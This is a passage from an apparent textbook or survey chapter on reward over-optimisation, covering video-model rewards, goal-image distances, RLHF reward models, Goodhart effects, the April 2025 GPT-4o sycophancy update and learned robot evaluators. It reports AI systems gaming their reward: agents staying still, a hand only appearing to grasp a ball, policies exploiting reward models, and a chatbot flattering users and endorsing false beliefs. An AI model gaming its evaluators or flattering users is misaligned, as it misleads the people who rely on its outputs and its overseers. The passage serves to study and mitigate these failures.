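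Now suppose the designers train the model on every fourth frame. The expert in the recordings has visibly moved by the next sampled frame, so the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to an arm still at rest and 0.5 to a correct first movement.

| Behaviour | Total reward, every frame | Total reward, every fourth frame |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still for 20 steps | $20\ln 0.9 = -2.1$ | $20\ln 0.05 = -59.9$ |
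| Lifts the lid, then holds it | $\ln 0.05 + 9\ln 0.5 + 10\ln 0.9 = -10.3$ | $10\ln 0.5 + 10\ln 0.9 = -8.0$ |

Training the video model on every frame gives the motionless agent about 8 more total reward than the agent that completes the task. An exploration bonus would have to exceed about 0.8 for each of the ten moving steps to reverse this ranking. The team instead trained the model on every fourth frame, which reverses the ranking without a bonus.

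The repair works for slow starts but doesn't remove their cause. In another test, the team replaced the video model with one that predicts a compressed description of the next frame, and rewarded agents when the prediction error was small. The agents often ended up in a fixed pose, which earned a high reward. The team also warns that where outcomes are random, an agent may come to prefer states that are easy to predict. If a task requires opening a drawer whose contents vary, the correct action leads to a frame that the model can't predict, so the agent receives less reward for it.

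Successful play can also differ from the video model's training data. In the Pong recordings, the expert's opponent never scored, so once an opponent scored against a learning agent, every later frame showed a number absent from that data. The agent then played more erratically, and covering the scoreboard made its play steadier. The agent could still have won from one point down, but its reward depended partly on whether the scoreboard matched the recordings.

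VIPER therefore measures how closely behaviour resembles the expert recordings and does not check whether the robot has reached the target state. Evaluators trained on success labels learn from some examples of failure, but expert recordings contain almost none, so the model cannot learn which departures from the recordings matter. A robot that dropped the lid at the last moment might lose reward on only a few frames, while one that found a quicker route could lose reward on most frames.

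### Rewards from diffusion models

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, score how predictable the situation is instead of how likely the observed frame was. They use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from a random pattern in several steps. The model generates possible next frames from the last two. After expert-like behaviour these come out similar, and after other behaviour they vary more. The reward is the negative entropy of the prediction,

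$$-H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{t-1},x_t)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\ln p_\theta(x' \mid x_{t-1},x_t)\big].$$

It is 0 if the model is certain of the next frame and about −2.3 if ten frames are equally likely.

The entropy score deals with one of VIPER's weaknesses. VIPER's score dropped on expert videos that were missing from its training data, even though the behaviour in them was just as good, while the entropy score stayed close to its best value. Huang and colleagues report improvements over the best competing method of 38% across seven gripper tasks and 35% across three tasks for a simulated hand. The reward also helped agents learn five tasks for which the model had no recordings.

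But every agent in the comparison also received a reward of 1 for completing the task. When the team removed this reward on two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, performance fell sharply. The video model guided the agent toward expert-like behaviour, but the agent still needed the completion reward to finish the task.

A motionless scene is also easy to predict, so an entropy reward, like a likelihood reward, can favour stillness. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Diffusion Reward on other tasks. A one-legged robot trained with it to stand scored 776, against 646 with the environment's own reward, but a two-legged robot trained to walk scored only 28, against 640. A bias toward stillness would produce this pattern, though the scores alone can't establish the cause.

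GenReward generates a video of the task from a description and rewards the agent for matching it. It adds a second reward for actions likely to lead to one chosen frame of that video. On a task of placing an object on a shelf, this raised the score from 154 to 814. The generated video can be wrong, and in one case the chosen frame showed a gripper that had not fully grasped the apple. Agents still improved when objects in the videos teleported. On a pick-and-place task, they scored 574 with these videos, 796 with normal ones and 454 without any. As with Diffusion Reward, the agents kept receiving the environment's reward throughout, which limits how far a bad video can mislead them.

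Scoring less of the image can also reduce the reward for irrelevant resemblance. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) predicts how the objects in a task should move and rewards the robot for moving them that way. The robot doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's hands, and a change in the background should matter less.

Likelihood and entropy are still used, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists both as ways to get a reward from a video model. Recent work tends to combine a reward for resemblance with a check on the outcome. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) reward a robot for staying close to its training recordings, measured by the average distance from the current image to the ten most similar recorded ones. They point out that a policy could raise this reward by remaining in familiar early states, so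 they keep a large penalty for episodes that end in failure.

This raised the success rate for unplugging an ethernet cable from 46% to 87%, compared with 72% for a reward based only on success and failure. The success rate for pulling the lid off a pen was 52% against 48%, a difference that could be due to chance in 50 trials. Attempts at the pen task usually failed because a grasp that looked correct slipped, which the camera could not show. The policy also has limited opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, because the method scores a fixed set of recorded attempts and then trains the policy on them once.

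### Distance to a picture of the goal

Designers can also give the agent a picture of the target state. An image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, processes both the goal picture and the current view. The reward is higher when the two embeddings are closer. Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, propose this for robot policies that take in images and instructions and output actions. If $z_t$ is the embedding of the current view and $z_g$ that of the goal picture, each with $d$ numbers, the reward is

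$$r_t = -\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert z_t - z_g\rVert^2.$$

The policy would train inside a world model that predicts the embeddings. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

An agent that sits still far from the goal now earns a low reward at every step, however predictable the scene is. But the reward still measures resemblance, so holding the cup in front of the lens would score well. Mastouri Kashani and colleagues also point out that many different pictures can show the same target state, and that the distance may not shrink steadily as the robot makes progress. They suggest adding a success classifier if the distance is not enough.

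Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the second problem in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. The average embedding distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner that minimised this distance reached only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and most of its failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they began. A linear formula could recover the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly, but the distance between embeddings was a poor measure of how far apart two positions were.

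Better prediction doesn't solve this. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. With plans five steps long, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. A robot often has to move away from the target first, for example to position its gripper, and a short plan is penalised for that move but ends before the robot benefits from it. An agent trained on the total reward of a whole episode could in principle learn to make such detours, so these planning results are only indirect evidence about the VLA-Dreamer proposal.

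*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It used a world model to predict the result of a robot's next few actions and trained the policy to prefer actions whose predicted result was closer to a goal image. On three kinds of simulated task, average success fell from 77.9% to 76.4%. The largest drop, from 78.7% to 73.9%, was on a task that requires the robot to avoid obstacles, a requirement that an image of the final state doesn't show. In a second version with more varied scenes, the average rose from 70.7% to 72.5%. Adding a reward for staying close to the demonstrator's actions raised the average in the first version to 82.8%. On a real arm, training with both rewards raised success from 57% to 62% when the goal was the final image, and to 70% when it was a nearby intermediate image.

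Using a learned distance can recover much of the lost performance. Singh trained a small network to predict how many steps separate two recorded frames and used its output in place of the embedding distance. Success on the faraway goals rose from 26% to 98% of 50 attempts, partly because the network had learned that crossing the wall takes longer. With a less accurate world model, the same approach reached only 34%, while distance between decoded positions reached 70%. The network had been trained mostly on real frames, and its estimates were unreliable for the predicted frames it had to score during planning.

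In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) instead adjust the embeddings so that later frames of a successful attempt lie closer to the goal than earlier ones. They start with attempts that begin near the goal, where the original distance works, and gradually move the starting points farther away. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a similar two-room world and from 82% to 96% in a maze, with 50 attempts each. The method doesn't need measurements of intermediate progress, but it does need a separate signal for whether each attempt reached the goal.

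## Language models trained against a model of human preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and nobody can supply a picture of the goal, but people can read two responses and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. RLHF is a standard way to fit chatbots to human preferences. Researchers have also used it to measure how far they can optimize a policy against a learned evaluator before the true reward starts to fall.

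### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model that has already learned from examples of good responses. It writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is usually another language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number. Developers fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If responses $a$ and $b$ have scores $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ is

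$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If $a$ scores 2 points more than $b$, this loss is 0.13 when the person chose $a$ and 2.13 when the person chose $b$, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses.

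Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. They can train the language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, often with a KL penalty. They can also use best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The reward model predicts human approval, but the goal is a response that is true and useful. The reward model can mispredict which response people would choose, and people can also choose the worse response. Christiano and colleagues ran into the second problem when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

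### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model mispredicts the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward.

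One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest as the number of samples grew.

| Responses sampled | Highest-scoring response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
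| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was the right one. With 100, its top-scoring answer had a much higher proxy score but a much lower score from the gold model. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it was not reliable on riddles either.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let a gold score of 0 be the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

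$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the scores up to 60,000.

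The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 3$, where $R = 3 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.9$. Extending the initial slope of 0.6 in a straight line would give 1.8. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 9, or choosing the best of about 22,000 responses. The whole gain disappears at $d = 6$, but reaching that point would take about $10^{16}$ responses, so sampling alone could not erase the gain in practice with these coefficients. Reinforcement learning can move much farther from the initial policy because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

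For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d \approx 7.4$, with a score of about 0.74. Because of the exponential, a small improvement in the reward model makes the peak much farther out and higher. Lowering $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.09, moves the peak to $d \approx 10.3$ and raises it to about 0.93. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

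Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak

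Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, so nearly all of the benefit came from a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

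Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much like stopping the run early, but did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

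The experiment also used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold and proxy models shared an architecture. The shape of the curves has held up better than the specific numbers. In a 2025 replication of the general set-up with other models, the true score of a policy trained against a fixed reward model again rose and then collapsed.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

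Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true score and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

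$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the signal and the noise have equal variance, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 1.5, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true score of 3. The expected true score falls short of the proxy score but still rises with it, because it is always a positive fraction of the proxy score. Noise of this kind can therefore flatten the gold curve but can't make it turn down.

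Extremal Goodhart can make the gold score fall, because optimisation pushes the policy into situations where the proxy's relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparison data. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model may then write answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their gold scores to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with the $\beta$ term. They associate regressional Goodhart with the shortfall in $\alpha$.

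Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with different goals deliberately exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

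### When very large errors are not rare enough

The regressional formula assumes well-behaved noise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for large $t$, so that one response in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy could copy the starting policy almost exactly, but replace one response in every 100,000 with one of these high-error responses. This would raise its average proxy reward by at least 10, while the KL divergence would be only about 0.00015. The true reward would hardly change, because 99,999 responses in 100,000 would be as good as before. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of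 about 10. A KL penalty that discourages this change when errors are light-tailed therefore has little effect when they are heavy-tailed.

Heavy tails also change the regressional effect. With normally distributed noise, a very high proxy score indicates a high true score, but when the noise is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, a very high proxy score almost certainly comes from a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this second case, the expected true score returns to the average of unselected responses as the required proxy score rises, so stronger selection can lower the true score even when the noise is independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome for power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's own, where higher proxy scores go with lower true scores among the top proxy scores.

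Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of text were ambiguous for one of the models, but overall the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

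So this failure was probably not the cause of over-optimisation in reward models of that period. But the guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are not independent of it. Designers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, though a policy can still exploit a capped reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

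Real users' preferences, unlike those of the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, are not correct by definition. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

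The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

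OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before the release, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

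The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained model against human judgements not used in its training. The A/B test was roughly such a check, but it still missed the problem because users' approval was also part of what the training had rewarded. A check catches this kind of error only if it measures something other than approval, such as whether the model endorses a claim known to be false. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

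This is the company's own early assessment, published a week after the release. It lists several contributing causes without measuring their separate effects, and it doesn't establish that the thumbs-up signal alone would have produced the same behaviour.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Sycophancy therefore increases if responses that endorse the false belief get larger factors on average than those that correct it.

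Suppose the starting policy endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the rest, and the preference model scores every endorsement 1 point higher than every correction. With a penalty of weight 1, training raises endorsement to 40%. With half that weight, it rises to 65%. If the starting policy never endorses the belief, endorsement stays at zero in both cases.

Only pairs with one endorsing and one correcting response can create the gap in scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap depends on the average log-odds of people's choices, so a majority preferring endorsement doesn't guarantee that endorsing responses score higher on average. If people prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correcting response 99% of the time in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. The average gap determines the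 direction of change when optimisation is weak, but under strong optimisation a few endorsing responses with extremely high scores can reverse that direction.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model can therefore improve honesty on most questions while reducing it on a large minority, and an average over all questions would hide the harm.

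They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the stronger bias would affect thumbs-up ratings, since users are rating answers to their own questions.

Their proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, training does not increase the rate of endorsement and changes the rest of the policy as little as possible. But applying the penalty requires detecting endorsement, which often takes the form of selective framing. The detector would be another learned evaluator, and the policy could learn to exploit it.

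### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, when training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that had learned to score responses. When a stronger judge evaluated the resulting policies, all of them showed much the same reward hacking as a policy trained without the penalty.

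These findings are compatible if the penalty mainly acts as early stopping. It helps when training would otherwise go past the peak and the designer happens to pick a weight that stops it in time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits how far a faulty reward can shift the policy but doesn't correct the reward.

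Stopping early, or otherwise limiting how far training changes a model, can also do harm. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies training on automatic checks of answers, reward hacking was already falling in one run without a penalty. Adding a strong penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it held the model to the mixture of right and wrong answers it had started with.

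Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They argue that exploitable errors are often sharp peaks, where a small change to a response changes its score a lot. The gradient is large near such peaks, so the penalty discourages the policy from approaching them but lets it move far from its starting point as long as the gradient stays small. The method outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments, including one in which a GPT model compared the responses. The supporting proof covers continuous actions, not text, and it doesn't cover broad, flat errors, which may well include a general preference for agreement.

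### Averaging several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that a response can't succeed by exploiting the mistakes of just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how far this can go. If $J$ reward models each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

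$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

| Reward models | Error variance, $\rho = 0$ | Error variance, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Averaging a hundred reward models removes 99% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 40% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and five models are enough to get most of that 40%. Reward models usually learn from similar data and start from similar language models, so we should expect their errors to be correlated. In the earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab review, ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training. But the policies could still exploit failures that all the members shared.

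Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble also can't reveal an error they all share. If five reward models each give flattering responses one point too many, their scores are identical to those of five accurate models in a world where flattery really does make a response one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality. World models have a similar problem, as Berger and colleagues found when their ensemble agreed on wrong predictions.

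If that outside evidence comes from another imperfect judge, its random mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two judges of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate model, whose mistakes are unlikely to coincide.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The remaining remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ if the coefficients stay the same. In the example with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, four stages would raise the score at $d \approx 7.4$ from 0.74 to about 1.76. Each additional stage adds less, and fresh data does not reduce the regressional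 losses in $\alpha$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judgements to provide the true score. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

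The details of each training round made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked nearly as well as pooling the data when the models were large, but not when they were small. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round also worked best. Language models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, because their responses had lost much of their variety, which left the algorithm little to reinforce.

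Training on fresh comparisons makes the reward model better at predicting the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, but fresh labels from people who prefer flattery would train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

Retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy's responses become training data for the next reward model. A policy that exploits an error produces a narrow set of responses, and a reward model trained on them may become less accurate on other responses. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped substantially.

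Their correction lowers a response's reward when retraining the reward model is likely to lower that response's score, since a falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated it. The practical version estimates this change from the last two versions of the reward model. They tested it by training a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, a separate judge preferred the corrected model's answer 242 times and the ordinary model's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the source of the preferences did better, winning 440 to 256. Most of the benefit therefore depended on access to the true preferences during training, which a reward model is meant to make unnecessary.

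## Robots rewarded by a model that judges camera images

A robot's reward model has to infer from camera images where real objects ended up, whereas a chatbot's reward model scores the same text that the user will read. An image can hide the outcome or show the right action done to the wrong object. General-purpose reward models for robots now exist, and robots trained on their scores often get better at their tasks. In the most closely measured case, though, a robot also began to open the wrong drawer more often, while the reward model's accuracy and the robot's success rate both looked good.

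### From one classifier per task to general-purpose judges

Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of clips to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball, but the hand only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes how the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball. A flat image gives little sense of depth, so people preferred these clips even though the hand held nothing. More comparisons of the same clips would only have confirmed the mistake, so the team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

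A classifier can also misjudge images that any person would judge correctly. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) examined a simple method that trains a classifier once, to separate examples of success from states a robot reaches by moving at random. Training the policy then causes distribution shift, because the policy reaches states that resemble neither group.

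The method, VICE, retrains the classifier throughout training. In each round, the policy acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the user's success examples from images of the policy's latest behavior, and the policy trains on the new scores. If a robot earns reward by holding a book in front of the shelf, the next round adds many such images to the failures, and their score drops. Once the policy starts to succeed, images of real successes are also labeled as failures. But they look like the user's examples, which are still labeled as successes, so the classifier gives them about even odds of being successes. Images of an exploit appear only among the failures, so their score keeps falling.

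In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier it hardly made any progress, finishing 2.71 metres from the goal on average. With VICE it finished 0.64 metres away. A robot rewarded only when it was actually in the goal area finished 1.61 metres away. VICE probably did better because its classifier also rewarded partial progress. These figures are averages of five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

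VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task in these tests. Singh and colleagues trained a real arm with only 80 examples, and VICE alone succeeded in all ten trials with the cloth, six with the book and none with the mug. Their full method, in which a person also answers questions, therefore needed those answers to score perfectly on the book and the mug.

These methods need a new classifier for every task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, started instead from Flamingo, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text. They gave it a video and asked whether the robot had followed its instruction. Human raters marked whether and when each recorded attempt succeeded, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers trained the model on clips of eight frames, one per second. A single network could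 then judge many tasks, including ones where success depends on a sequence of events that one picture can't show.

### General-purpose evaluators in 2026

In their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues list 114 robot evaluators that build on pretrained models. They point out that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failed outcomes that its negative examples cover. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so developers have to create examples of failure.

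*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents models that grade a robot's finished attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). It creates examples of failure from successful videos, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

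Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose grades people had checked. Their 8-billion-parameter model came first. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data to estimate progress, came 11th, with an average error of nearly a full grade. They also used both models' scores as rewards to train a real robot arm, without adapting either model to the arm or its tasks.

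| Source of the reward | Average error, in grades | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| A person | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. On the towel task, the arm trained on Gemini's scores went from one success to two, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't cover Google's successor to that model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.

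In simulation, too, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective guide to how well training will go. However, their measure averages accuracy over every kind of failure, so a model can do well on it and still give high rewards to one kind of failure, which a policy could learn to exploit.

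*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model predicts how far the task has progressed at each frame, whether the task is finished, and which of two recordings shows the task done better. The comparisons let the team use failed attempts that nobody had graded, because a failed attempt only has to rank below a successful one. The training data also includes successful videos played partly backwards, and videos paired with the instruction for a different task, which count as zero progress.

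Adding the comparisons and then the failed attempts made the model's scores agree better with the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added too.

A real robot arm's success rate at a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of training on Robometer's scores. An arm trained on scores from the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues say RoboReward did worse because it often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

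Off-the-shelf models can fail completely. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used one to reward a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often scored the attempt as a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

The team rewrites the model's instruction without changing the model itself. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program keeps those that make fewer mistakes on a handful of demonstrations. The program's score weights the rate of correct rejections a hundred times as heavily as the rate of recognised successes. A wording that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that find such a wording rarely move on to a better one, so the team runs several searches and keeps the best result. Policies trained with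 the rewritten instructions did better, including on a real robot arm.

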